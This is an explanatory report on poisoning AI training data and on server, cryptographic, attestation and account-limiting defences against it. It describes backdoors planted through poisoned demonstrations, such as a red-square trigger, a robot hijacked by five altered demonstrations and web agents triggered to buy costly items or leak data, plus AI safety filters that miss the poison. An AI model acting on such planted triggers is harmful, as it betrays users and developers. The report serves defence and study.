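| Four AI safety filters, screening directly poisoned data | The best caught 7.5% and wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean samples | The best caught 7.8% and wrongly flagged 51.8% |
| The same filters, screening data from poisoned environments | The best caught 69.3% with no false alarms | The best caught 20.8% and wrongly flagged 50.3% |
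| Two filters watching an agent trained in a poisoned environment | Leak rates of 84.6% and 92.7%, against 91.7% with no filter | Leak rate of 100% with either filter |
| A detector based on changes to the model's weights, for backdoored base models | Caught every attack but flagged every clean task | Caught every attack but flagged 97% of clean tasks |

The filter that caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples would still have left 372 in the data. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough to plant a backdoor, because 225 samples did so in the first attack. However, leaks only began to appear at 225 samples, and that experiment used a different trigger, so the filter might have weakened the attack considerably. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the filters' failures to judging inputs and outputs in isolation. For example, sending a customer's details to another service may be part of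 the task or a theft, depending on what the user asked for.

### Correct actions with a visual trigger

An attacker can mislead an imitating model without falsifying any actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations from a program trained to drive a simulated racing car. They added a red square, three pixels wide, to the corner of some images in which the program was correctly accelerating. The model imitating the program learned to associate the square with acceleration.

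Marking 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to make the trained model accelerate nearly every time the square appeared. Its normal driving hardly changed. It averaged 839 points, compared with 841 for a model trained on clean data. A less conspicuous patch of random-looking pixels worked about 80% of the time.

Accelerating on a straight road does little harm, so the attack's effect depends on timing. Kalra and colleagues showed the square at most 100 times per drive. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score from 833 to 795. When they waited until the model gave a high probability to some other action, the score fell to about −4,700. One wrong action at a bend could push the car into situations that the demonstrations had not covered, where its errors compounded.

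Because every recorded action is correct, a reviewer who checks only the actions will find nothing wrong. Replaying the actions to check their result would also miss the attack, unless the developer compares the images too. The attack is limited to actions that honest demonstrators already perform. For a browser agent, these could include clicking "confirm" or "delete", which are correct on some pages and harmful on others.

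### Five demonstrations in five hundred

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a robot carry out a full task other than the one it was given. For example, a robot told to move a bowl instead puts a particular cup on a plate if that cup is in view. For one set of simulated tasks, the researchers replaced five of 500 demonstrations. The resulting model completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of runs with the cup present, and the instructed task in 95.2% of runs without it. A published clean model scored 97.6% on the same tasks.

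The simulated robot had actually carried out the movements in all five poisoned demonstrations and succeeded, and the recorded actions had passed an independent replay before the researchers used them. The attack then redraws the cup in the recorded images to make it a stronger trigger. Replaying the actions can confirm that they put a cup on a plate, but not that anybody asked for this. Unlike the red square, this poisoning leaves a visible contradiction that a reviewer could catch, because the instruction mentions a bowl but the robot moves a cup.

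A worker who only submits data would be in a weaker position than this attacker, who also had the model's weights and controlled its training. Even so, five demonstrations can be enough to disrupt a model without making it do what the attacker wants. Two earlier attacks that used ordinary training on the same five demonstrations made the robot fail its original task in 93.6% and 87.4% of runs, but completed the attacker's task in only 7.6% and 14.8%.

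Tuning the cup's appearance mattered more than the special training method. The attack's success rate was only 20.4% with the full training method and an untuned cup, but 68.8% with a tuned cup and a simpler method that mixed clean and poisoned updates. An attacker who could download the same open model might tune the cup in advance, although Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker without control over the training.

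The attack was also tested on a physical robot arm, with two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its original task in 72. In simulation, another 5,000 steps of training on clean demonstrations lowered the attack's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%.

### From robots and simulators to browsers

Of these poisoning experiments, only those by Boisvert and colleagues on WebArena trained web agents on data that an outside supplier could have poisoned. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) also attacked web agents, in a simulated shop. Their backdoor makes the agent buy the most expensive item when several triggers appear in the right order, first in the user's request and then on the pages that follow. It worked nearly every time, and the agents sometimes did better on ordinary tasks than before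 the attack. But the attacker controlled all of the training, so the experiment shows more about what a malicious model provider could do than what a worker could.

The link between a trigger and an action should carry over from robots to browsers, because both kinds of model learn by reproducing recorded actions. The numbers are less likely to carry over, because a red square stands out on a simulated racetrack that looks much the same throughout, while real web pages are full of badges and advertisements that change from visit to visit. An agent that reads the page's text and structure instead of a screenshot would miss the square, but it could still respond to hidden text, as the agents on WebArena did.

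The demonstrators differ too, because AI agents made the recordings in the browser experiments. No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons demonstrations people recorded in a browser, or that measures how much careless human browsing harms the trained model. People take more varied routes than a program does, and that variety might hide a trigger from the model or a poisoned step from a reviewer.

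## Checking submissions on the server

A developer cannot stop software on a worker's machine from altering a page, but it can reduce how much of each record comes from that machine. Makers of online games face the same problem, because players run the game on their own computers and some of them cheat. *Fast-Paced Multiplayer (Part I)*, Gambetta's guide for game programmers, gives the rule "don't trust the player". The player's computer sends only inputs, such as key presses, and the server runs the game and sends back the results. A player who edits their copy of the game still can't walk through a wall, because the server determines every player's official position.

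Other games leave more of the work to the client and check what it reports. *Dealing with latency*, from the documentation for the widely used game engine Unity, describes simple server checks, such as checking that a player has not jumped to an impossible place. *Server-side Verification of Client Behavior in Online Games* (Bethea, Cochran and Reiter, 2010) presents a much stricter check. Its software analyses the approved game program, treats the player's inputs as unknowns, and works out whether any inputs could have made that program send the messages the server received. If none could, the player has modified the program. *Toward Online Verification of Client Behavior in Distributed Applications* (Cochran and Reiter, 2013) presents a faster version that often kept up with play in TetriNET, a networked version of Tetris.

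This check would do almost nothing to protect a preference label, because the approved page can always send either "A" or "B", depending on what the user clicks. Similarly, a game server accepts inputs from a program that aims perfectly on a player's behalf, because those inputs are all legal.

### Keeping the official record of a comparison

In a labelling task, the server can keep its own record of everything except the worker's choice. Before sending a comparison, it stores the prompt, both responses, their order on the page, the worker's account and the time. It also gives the comparison a long random identifier that works only once. The page sends back only the identifier and "left" or "right", and the server looks up which response the worker chose.

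This design prevents a worker from inventing a comparison or attaching a label to different text, because the server ignores any text the client sends. Sending the same request twice adds nothing, because the server has already marked the identifier as used. If the server also ties each identifier to one account and chooses the comparisons itself, an attacker can't request comparisons on a particular subject. The attacker might still skip tasks until that subject comes up, so the server should limit skipping too.

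The server should also measure reading time with its own clock, since a script can report any time. Suppose the two responses total 600 words and a person reads 250 words a minute. Reading both takes about 2.4 minutes, so nobody who answers within ten seconds has read them in full. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of care, because a program can wait three minutes and a person can leave the page open without reading it. The server also has to send one comparison at a time. If it sends ten together, it can't measure how long the worker spent on each.

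### What a content hash proves

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same string. Before sending a comparison, the server can compute

h = H(identifier, prompt, left response, right response).

When the label arrives, the server uses a secret key to sign h together with the choice, the account and the time. If anyone later edits a response or reverses a choice in the stored file, the signature no longer matches. The developer can therefore detect changes made between signing and the start of training, for instance while a vendor transfers the files.

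This protection depends on who holds the key, because a vendor that runs the labelling server could sign false labels itself. The protection also ends once the training software has read the file, so the tampered library that Entezami and Naseh tested could load correctly signed labels and then reverse them in memory.

The hash establishes only which texts the server sent, so it would still match if a browser extension swapped the two responses on the worker's screen. Having the page hash its own contents and send back the result doesn't help. The extension can wait until the hash has been sent before swapping the texts, or it can send the correct hash itself. If it swaps them with a style rule, even a hash computed after the swap will match.

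### Replaying a demonstration

The server can check more in a demonstration, because it can try to reproduce the results of the user's actions on a website. Cochran and Reiter mention an earlier defence in which the server runs its own copy of the client on the user's inputs. Replay does this with a recorded browser session.

To fix the starting state, the developer saves a snapshot of the website's database and files and sets the browser version, window size, language, cookies and clock. The server also sets the random seed, the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices. While the worker does the task, the recorder logs every input and its time. The server then restores the snapshot on its own machine and replays the inputs with their recorded timing, waiting for pages to load. It compares the outcome with what the worker claimed, for example by checking a shop's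 database for an order with the right items.

Replay works because

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, z_t),

where s_t is the complete state of the browser and website at step t, a_t is the worker's action, and z_t is everything else that can affect what happens next, such as random numbers and the time. If the developer fixes s_0 and every z_t, the actions determine everything that follows. A worker who claims an order that never went through will have submitted a log that doesn't produce it.

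The developer can also discard the worker's screenshots and train on new ones from the replay. This removes fabricated screens and visual triggers, like the red square in the racing experiment, unless the trigger was part of the website.

Live websites are much harder to replay. A price may change or a product sell out before the server repeats the session, and replaying a purchase would buy the item again. Pages also vary because of advertisements, experiments that show visitors different layouts, and loading order. Suppose each step of an honest demonstration independently replays correctly 98% of the time. All the steps of a ten-step demonstration then replay correctly with probability 0.98^10, or 82%, and those of a 20-step one with probability 67%. A check that requires every step to replay correctly would therefore reject 18% of honest ten-step demonstrations and 33% of honest 20-step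 ones.

Comparing only the final result would tolerate more variation, but some of the clicks might then have landed on a different page from the one the worker saw, and the model would learn from the mismatch. A developer can avoid most of these problems by building its own copies of websites, as WebArena did, but it loses the variety of real sites.

Replaying every session also takes a lot of computing. *SelectAudit*, a proposal for multiplayer games, points out that recomputing hundreds of thousands of game states can overload the server, and recommends random checks. It combines these with a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets someone commit to a long log with one short string and reveal any part of it later. Nobody can then rewrite an entry after learning the server will check it.

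If a developer replays a randomly chosen share q of all demonstrations, the chance of replaying at least one of a worker's n false ones is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 5%, the chance of catching a worker is 99.4% if they submit 100 false demonstrations but only 23% if they submit five. Random checks are therefore better at catching workers who cheat routinely than those who submit a few carefully placed false records.

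A harmful demonstration can pass even a complete replay. The poisoned recordings in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* passed a replay because the robot had carried out the movements. Similarly, if a worker buys the right coffee and also sends the customer's address to a stranger, both actions will replay correctly. The developer has to check what else changed on the website and whether the instruction called for it. Replay also can't show whether a person or an AI agent supplied the inputs.

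### Running the browser on the collector's machine

A developer that can't replay a live website can record the session in a remote browser, which runs on the developer's machine instead of the worker's. The worker receives only a video of the screen and sends back clicks and key presses, which the developer's machine applies to the page. The recorder runs on that machine too, so the screenshots, page structure and web addresses all come from equipment the developer controls.

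An extension on the worker's computer can no longer edit the page's text, replace its functions or rewrite its requests, because the page isn't on that computer. The worker can't submit a fabricated screenshot or add a visit to a page that never loaded. But software on the worker's computer still controls the picture the worker sees and the inputs the collector's machine receives.

Malicious software could still carry out a cruder version of the swapped-answers attack by exchanging the left and right halves of the video. The worker would click on the right-hand response, and the remote browser would register a click on the other one. To prevent this, the developer could print a random code beside each response and ask the worker to type the code of the better one. The codes would move with the responses, so exchanging the halves would no longer reverse the label. More capable software could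 read the picture and swap the codes or change what the worker typed. Sending text as a picture also excludes people who use screen readers, unless the developer gives them another way to work.

Remote browsers do little to stop workers from using AI, since many AI agents already work from screenshots. They do nothing to stop a worker from deliberately picking the worse response, and they record a poisoned web page like any other page.

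The worker has to put up with some delay. Gambetta gives the example of a connection that takes 50 milliseconds each way, so a player sees the result of a key press a tenth of a second later. That is noticeable, and half a second makes a game unplayable. People comparing two responses can tolerate more delay because they spend most of their time reading. Recording a demonstration involves more typing and scrolling, and the picture updates only after each signal has made the round trip.

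The delay may cost more than the remote machine and its outgoing data. If the video uses 2 megabits per second, outgoing data costs $0.09 per gigabyte, and the machine costs $0.10 an hour, they add about $0.18 to each hour of work. If the delay makes a worker who earns $20 an hour take 5% longer, it adds another $1 in wages. These prices are illustrative, and a commercial remote-browser service could charge much more.

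Privacy and access can be bigger obstacles. A worker who needs a personal account has to log in on the collector's machine, which exposes the password and any private pages to its operator. Some websites also block browsers that run in data centres. Developers pay people for demonstrations partly to reach such sites.

### Notarised sessions on other people's websites

If workers have to use their own browsers and accounts, notarised sessions can provide some independent evidence of what happened. An ordinary recording of encrypted traffic would not convince a third party, because the browser and the website both hold the secret keys that protect a TLS session. The worker's computer could therefore forge a reply from the website afterwards and encrypt it correctly.

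DECO and TLSNotary, two systems for notarising web sessions, deal with this by splitting the browser's keys between the worker's software and a second party, the notary. DECO relies on multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other (Bouchiha, Rabah and colleagues, 2026, *DARTIC*). The worker's software and the notary use it to handle the encrypted session jointly. The software must commit to a record of the session before it gets the missing key material, so it can't use the complete keys to forge a reply and add it to the record. The worker then reveals some parts of the record, such as an order confirmation, and hides others, such as a password.

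To the website, the session looks like an ordinary visit, and the site doesn't need to cooperate. The notary can observe when the session took place and roughly how much data passed, but not the hidden contents. The developer learns which site was involved and whatever the worker chooses to reveal. A valid proof shows that the site sent the revealed replies during that session, and can also cover the requests the worker's browser sent.

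The developer has to trust the notary not to conspire with the worker, because together they hold the complete keys and could forge a session. The developer can avoid this risk by acting as the notary itself.

Notarisation covers only the traffic between the browser and the website. If a submitted screenshot shows a price of $8 and the notarised page shows $12, the developer knows something is wrong. But if an extension showed the worker a false price while the recorder saved the real one, the two records would match. Scrolling, mouse movements and clicks don't appear in the traffic unless they send something to the site. Handling the encryption jointly is also slower than ordinary browsing, so notarising one page that confirms the result is more practical than notarising an entire session.

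### Zero-knowledge proofs for crowd work

Workers and buyers may also distrust the organiser that collects the answers, combines them and decides what to pay. With a zero-knowledge proof, the organiser can convince them that it did a calculation correctly without showing them the private data it used. *Trustless Feedback* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such proofs to protect the privacy and integrity of crowdsourced feedback for reinforcement learning.

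*Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents zkTI, a protocol for questions that several people answer. Each worker first commits to their answers, which fixes the answers without revealing them to other workers. The organiser combines the answers, giving more weight to workers it considers reliable, then updates its estimate of each worker's reliability by comparing their answers with the combined result. The organiser then proves that it used the committed answers and did this arithmetic correctly. The protocol has no obvious use for votes in a chatbot, because each user brings a different prompt and each comparison gets only one answer.

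*AVeCQ* (Koutsos, Damle and colleagues, 2024) adds anonymity. Workers prove that they hold a valid certificate and are using their latest reputation score, without revealing their identity or the score. The organiser proves that the final answer and each change in reputation follow the published rules, and workers can use these proofs to claim the payment they are due.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar proofs after training, when one company buys reward-model scores from another. The seller might use a cheaper model or return a score from an old request. In the paper's tests, an ordinary proof of the calculation stayed valid after six kinds of substitution, such as swapping the request it belonged to, so the proposed system ties the proof to the request and the agreed model.

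| System | What a valid proof establishes | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkTI (Liu and colleagues) | The organiser correctly ran one round of the stated algorithm on the committed answers | For 30 workers and 100 questions, 24–68 seconds to produce and from 1 millisecond to 2.4 seconds to check |
| AVeCQ (Koutsos and colleagues) | Workers used their current reputation scores, and the organiser followed the published rules for answers, reputation and payment | Under 8 minutes for 39 workers to answer one question, with a fee of about $4 per response |
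| VRMaaS (Liao and colleagues) | A score came from the agreed reward model and belongs to the stated request | 50–206 seconds to produce and 2–5 seconds to check, for each score |

The zkTI times are for a single round, whereas the algorithm normally repeats until its estimates settle, so a full run could take several proofs. AVeCQ's fee pays for storing a response on Ethereum, a public blockchain, at March 2023 prices. At that rate, 39 workers would pay about $158 in total to establish whether one photograph contains a duck. (The paper also gives a figure for Ethereum's unit of computation that would imply $24 per response, but the $4 figure fits its totals for whole tasks.)

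AVeCQ also needs a trusted registrar to issue the certificates. Bouchiha and colleagues replace the registrar with a committee. In their system, a worker produces a proof in less than 3 seconds, and combining 1,024 proofs cuts the time to check them from 8.7 seconds to 0.96.

Proving every reward-model score would be impractical during training. Wu's experiment scored 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and proving those scores one at a time would take more than seven days at the fastest rate in the table. Liao and colleagues intend their system for later audits and for settling payments. Converting the reward models to arithmetic that suits the proofs also changed which response ranked higher in 1% to 6.5% of pairs.

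None of these proofs shows that a label is sincere, because each starts from the submitted answer. On a real dataset of 108 questions, the algorithms in zkTI were right 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a simple majority vote. A valid proof could therefore accompany results of which more than a fifth were wrong. Koutsos and colleagues acknowledge that workers may give the answer they expect to win instead of the one they believe, and that two extra colluding workers can overturn a majority of one. A reward model trained on reversed labels would also pass Liao and colleagues' check, since they do not claim to prove that the model is well trained.

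*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that under existing training methods, a single person who misreports strategically can move a model arbitrarily far from what would best serve the labellers as a group. Signature and hash checks might not catch this, because all of that person's labels could carry valid signatures and correct hashes.

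## Attesting devices and limiting accounts

Server checks do not establish what software a worker's device is running or whether fifty accounts belong to fifty people. With remote attestation, a chip in the device signs a statement about the device's software, which the developer can verify remotely. Identity checks make each account harder to get, and rate limits cap the number of labels it can supply.

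### How a device proves what it is running

Most modern computers and phones contain a component that their owner cannot reconfigure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explained in 2023 that it may be a separate chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or a protected part of the device called a secure enclave. The component comes with a secret signing key.

When the device starts, each piece of software is measured before it runs, which means that the piece before it computes its hash. In a TPM, a register R collects the measurements by the rule

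R_new = H(R_old, H(next piece of software)).

Software can add a measurement to R but cannot set R to a value of its choice. If someone has altered the operating system, R ends up with a different value from the expected one, and software that runs later cannot correct it.

When the worker opens the labelling site, the server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the challenge together with R and returns the result. The server checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key, that the signature is valid, and that the reply contains the new challenge, which prevents anyone from resending an old reply. It then admits the device if R is on a list of approved values. Each software update can change R, so the developer has to keep the list current or the server will reject honest workers' devices.

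### What a labelling platform would learn

A valid reply shows that a genuine device started with approved software. This would detect malware that had replaced part of the operating system, but malware that arrives later as an ordinary program may leave R unchanged.

A harmful browser extension, such as the one that swaps two answers, also goes undetected if the measurements cover nothing beyond the operating system or the browser. EFF notes that an attestation can list extensions too. The developer would then have to decide which extensions to allow and recheck each one after every update. These checks would still miss changes to logic that an extension loads from a remote server, as the fake AI assistants that Underhill describes did.

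The server must also tie the attestation to the label. Otherwise a worker could get a signed reply from a clean laptop and send the labels from another machine. The chip could sign a hash of each label along with the challenge, but this wouldn't show whether the worker's choice had been reversed before signing.

Attestation does not measure what the worker does. A worker can photograph both responses with a phone, ask a chatbot which is better, and click its answer on the attested laptop. In Byers's example, a computer controls the mouse and keyboard, so no person even needs to click.

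### Attestation on the open web

Google's Web Environment Integrity (WEI), which Wiser announced in May 2023, would have let any website request an attestation. Chrome was to support it first on Android. Wiser argued that fraud harms users as well as companies, because fake engagement spreads disinformation and automated buyers take concert tickets from real people. Websites already try to recognise real devices by collecting identifying details about each browser, and Wiser hoped attestation would be a more private replacement for this tracking.

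The proposal's expected uses also included helping websites block automation tools that post fake reviews or create accounts in bulk, which is close to what a labelling site needs. EFF conceded that there was "arguably some truth" in the anti-fraud claims, but objected that everyone would give up control of their own computer to solve the websites' problem. A person could refuse to send an attestation but could no longer send a false description of the device, as some privacy tools do to prevent tracking.

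Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that users would have lost control to both the attester and websites. The attester would decide which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and then each website would decide which browsers to admit. If websites adopted lists of approved browsers, building a new browser would become virtually impossible.

Google considered a "holdback", in which Chrome would withhold the attestation for a small share of devices that could have supplied one. A website that refused everyone without an attestation would then turn away some ordinary Chrome users, whose complaints might discourage the practice. But if Chrome withheld 5% of attestations, a site that required one would reject 5% of honest visitors with suitable devices. If the site dropped the requirement, it could not distinguish those visitors from attackers who chose not to send an attestation.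 Wiser said that anti-fraud companies had already warned that holdbacks would make the signal less valuable. EFF doubted that a small holdback would restrain websites, and pointed out that Google's advertising business would gain from keeping it small.

Google abandoned WEI later in 2023, but Apple had deployed a narrower system the year before. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), a draft by engineers from Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare, proposed tokens that let a service limit access without tracking who its visitors are. In Apple's version, a device that passes attestation receives limited batches of single-use tokens over time. A token would show a labelling site that Apple vouched for the visitor's device and that the device had not used up its allowance.

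Mozilla says Apple's tokens show that rate limits work and can protect privacy. It objects that the tokens depend on hardware that its manufacturer ultimately controls, so their wider use would tie web access to expensive devices from a few companies. The design also relies on the party that vouches for the device and the party that issues the token not conspiring to track the user.

Google returned to attestation in 2026 through reCAPTCHA, the test that Arena was adding to its site. CAPTCHAs are traditionally puzzles, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus, but according to Mozilla, AI now solves them faster and more reliably than people do. In the new reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, the user instead scans a QR code with a phone. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reports that an Android phone must have a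 recent version of Google Play Services, so phones whose owners have removed Google's software fail the test by default.

Doctorow (2026) makes EFF's case against the system in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*. The system uses the phone's security hardware to attest to the device, which lets companies shut out people who chose an independent version of Android for its privacy. Doctorow adds that people with photosensitive epilepsy or poor contrast vision use add-ons to make pages safe or readable, and that attestation would let a site refuse them until they turned the add-ons off. For a labelling site, a successful scan would show that someone with an approved phone was available at that moment, but that person could then leave an AI agent to do the comparisons.

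*Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) describes another check that Google is testing, in which the user waves or makes another gesture at a webcam and a model locates 21 points on the hand. Testers had reportedly already fooled it with a stock picture. Anyone who cannot complete the gesture gets the older visual and audio puzzles instead. People without a camera and some people with disabilities need this alternative, but it also lets an attacker who can solve the puzzles bypass the gesture check.

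Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from abusive traffic, runs much of the infrastructure for anonymous tokens but warns against relying on attested devices. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) proposes judging any new method by whether anyone can still build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and get access to the web. Cloudflare says "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

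These objections apply more strongly to ordinary users who rate a chatbot's replies than to contractors, who are paid, have agreed to terms, and can be given a separate machine for the job. EFF itself opposed banning attestation and thought it might suit voting machines, whose makers need to check equipment in the field. A laptop that a developer owns and lends to a contractor is similar.

### Devices that the employer controls

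On a company-managed laptop, the employer chooses the operating system and holds the administrator's password. It can block all browser extensions except those on a short list, which would keep out the answer-swapping extension. It can also switch off the developer tools and use attestation to confirm that these settings are still in force. For long contracts, this is probably the most effective protection against third-party software.

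The hourly cost of supplying a laptop depends on how long each person works. A $600 laptop (an illustrative price that excludes delivery and support) adds $0.60 to each hour of labelling if a contractor uses it for 1,000 hours. If a crowd worker does ten hours and keeps the laptop, it adds $60 an hour. Supplying laptops is therefore impractical for users who only rate a response a couple of times a month.

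A company that issues managed laptops still can't be sure who is using them. In *Arizona Woman Sentenced for $17M Information Technology Worker Fraud Scheme* (2025), the US Department of Justice describes how North Korean workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The companies sent laptops to what they thought were their employees' homes. An accomplice in Arizona kept the laptops running in her house while the workers operated them from abroad, and investigators seized more than 90. Each laptop could have passed an attestation because it was a genuine company device running the company's software.

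A lockdown browser, which universities use for exams, is a cheaper way to restrict a worker's own computer. Safe Exam Browser, an open-source program developed at ETH Zurich, fills the screen and prevents the student from switching to other programs. It can also send the exam server a value computed from its own files and settings, which lets the server recognise an unmodified copy. Because software computes this value on a machine the student controls, the value is weaker evidence than a signature from a security chip.

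The restrictions work badly for some labelling tasks. A worker comparing two answers about tax law may need to look up the law, and a browser that blocks every other site would encourage guessing. Demonstrations need access to ordinary websites, often in several tabs. A lockdown browser also cannot detect whether a worker is using a phone.

### Attesting the input instead of the machine

Researchers have also tried to attest that a person pressed a key or moved a mouse, without trusting the rest of the computer. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) put a small trusted program underneath the operating system. The program monitored the keyboard and mouse, and attested to a request only if it came shortly after physical input. A TPM let the remote server confirm that the trusted program was genuine.

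They tested the idea on records of keyboard and mouse activity from 328 people at Intel, combined with records of attacks. They estimated that it would remove more than 92% of the spam that got past a well-tuned filter without blocking any legitimate email. Spam depends on sending many messages, and a program that can send only when someone is typing can't send most of them.

An attacker can falsify preference labels without submitting extra ones. If an extension has swapped the answers, a real worker still clicks, so the trusted program would attest to every reversed label. The method would be more effective against a script that worked through a queue of comparisons overnight.

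*Fidelius*, by Eskandarian, Cogan and colleagues (2019), protects what the user types even if an attacker controls the browser and the operating system. Small devices sit between the computer and its keyboard and screen. They encrypt key presses before the computer receives them and decrypt protected material before it reaches the screen. Inside the computer, only a hardware enclave, a sealed area of the processor, can read the data. The researchers built a working version and found that the delay on protected pages was acceptable and that other pages were unaffected.

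This design comes closest to stopping the swapped-answers attack, because it protects both what the person sees and what the person enters. For labelling, it would have to protect both responses on their way to the screen as well as the worker's choice on its way back. If it protected only the choice, an extension could still swap the responses before the worker judged them. Every worker would also need the extra devices and a processor with Intel's SGX enclaves, which Intel has since dropped from its newer consumer processors. The design would not detect a worker who copies a chatbot's answer.

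### How many accounts an attack needs

None of these measures stops one person from using several devices and several accounts. The usual protection is to limit what each account can do. If an attack requires m false labels and each account may supply at most L, the attacker needs m/L accounts, rounded up. With a limit of 50 labels per account, the attacker in the earlier example would need three accounts to supply 150 false labels.

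Three accounts are enough only if the attacker can choose the subject and supply 150 of the project's 200 labels on it. On a public site, an attacker's votes usually add to the honest votes rather than replace them. If 200 honest votes split 180 to 20 in favour of the better response, 160 false votes produce only a tie. To reach the margin of −0.85, the attacker needs eight accounts to cast 400 false votes, which bring the totals to 180 and 420.

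If the developer assigns comparisons at random, the attacker needs many more accounts. The subject made up 200 of the 100,000 labels, so an account that judges 50 random comparisons will see an average of 0.1 on that subject. To receive 150 of them, the attacker would need about 1,500 accounts and would have to do three-quarters of the project's labeling.

The price of an account depends on what the site checks. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index* (2025) tracks what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. The average was $0.26 with an American phone number and $4.93 with a Japanese one.

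| Attacker's position | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.26 each | Cost at $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the subject and supplies 150 of its 200 labels | 3 | $0.78 | $14.79 |
| Adds votes to 200 honest ones | 8 | $2.08 | $39.44 |
| Receives comparisons at random | 1,500 | $390 | $7,395 |

The real cost would be higher, since the attacker also has to keep the accounts from looking related. But a limit of 50 labels with a check by text message would barely hinder an attacker who could choose the subject. Cutting the limit to five would raise the first figure to 30 accounts and $7.80, but would also discard most of the feedback from enthusiastic honest users. Random assignment would hinder the attacker far more at no cost to the developer, but it is impossible where users bring their own prompts.

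### Identity checks and rented accounts

Paid platforms can ask for proof of identity as well as a phone number. A typical check compares a photograph of a passport or driving licence with a short video of the applicant's face. If the platform also refuses to register the same document twice, an attacker needs a separate identity for each account.

The identity check shows that the document's owner took part at registration. The owner can later rent out the account by handing over the password, and the account stays verified. The renter may simply want work but live in a country where the platform does not hire. The North Korean scheme used stolen identities and a local helper to get round both the identity check and the managed laptop.

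An attacker who rents an account can cover the rent with the wages it earns. At an illustrative wage of $0.50 a label, 50 false labels earn $25, so an attacker who pays less than that in rent makes money while poisoning the data. Paying only after review removes some of this advantage, provided that the review can detect the false labels.

A platform can repeat the face check while someone works. Like random replays of demonstrations, random face checks mostly catch people who cheat often. If the platform checks 10% of sessions, someone who rents an account for 20 sessions has an 88% chance of being checked at least once, but someone who submits all 50 labels in one session has only a 10% chance. The checks also don't help if the account's owner stays nearby to pass them or is the attacker.

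### Anonymous tokens

A site that collects votes from the public may not want to ask voters for identification. Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol, lets visitors prove that they passed an earlier check without revealing who they are. After the check, an issuer gives the visitor tokens. Another website can later confirm that a token is genuine but cannot link it to the person who received it. The protocol began as a way to spare users of Tor, an anonymity network, from repeatedly solving Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs.

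One version relies on blind signatures. The issuer has a public key (n, e) and a secret number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, modulo n, gives back the original number. The visitor's browser picks a random token, hashes it to a number x, picks another random number r, and sends

b = x · r^e mod n.

The issuer returns b^d, which equals x^d · r mod n. The browser divides by r to get x^d, a valid signature on x. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which should give x. The issuer saw only b, which could have come from any token because r was random, so it cannot recognise the token when the visitor spends it. The website keeps a list of spent tokens so that each works only once.

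If a site requires one token per vote and the issuer gives each person 50, nobody can cast more than 50 votes without passing the check again. Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' network addresses. It also describes the main weakness, which is that nobody can cancel the remaining tokens of a visitor who has 100 and misbehaves in the first session. Websites also have no easy way to report back that an issuer's tokens keep coming from abusers, which makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust.

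Cloudflare explains the difficulty as a choice among decentralised, anonymous and accountable access to the web. So far, no widely deployed system has made the same people both anonymous and accountable. People give up anonymity when they use ordinary accounts.

### PACT

In June 2026 Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which aims to keep users anonymous while letting a website change someone's allowance after issuing it. Mozilla gives the fullest description of the design. The process begins with an Anchor, a website where the user already has something that an attacker cannot easily copy, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing. The Anchor gives the user's browser a batch of tokens called Endorsements.

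When the user visits another site, the browser redeems an Endorsement with that site's Moderator. The Moderator, often the site itself, sets the limits. It can confirm that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors it trusts, but can't tell which one. It returns a Credential containing a hidden counter.

The browser presents the Credential on each visit. The Moderator can check that the counter is above a threshold and then raise or lower the counter, without learning its value or linking the visit to earlier ones. The Moderator cuts someone off by refusing to return an updated Credential. A user with no suitable Endorsement can still obtain a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or opening an account, so an attacker may be able to as well.

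PACT limits how much a visitor can do and does not prove that a person is present. Mozilla's design lets an AI agent carry its user's Credentials, although The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* describes the token as proof that "a real person is behind the session". The user remains answerable for what the agent does, but sending an agent to vote on 50 comparisons would be within the rules. An agent's operator can also run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents. Support for agents was deliberate. Schlesinger (2026), a Google engineer who reported on the London workshop where the design took shape, wrote that the group counted browser AI agents among the user agents it wanted to help.

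A site that collects votes could still use PACT to make each extra identity cost money, though how much would depend on the weakest Anchor the site accepted. The Moderator cannot see which Anchor backed an Endorsement, so everyone has to start with the same allowance, and Mozilla expects sites to set it to suit the weakest Anchor. If one accepted Anchor requires only a phone number, the attacker's starting price is the $0.26 in the table, whatever the other Anchors require. Someone with accounts at three Anchors might also obtain three Credentials, unless the final design prevents it.

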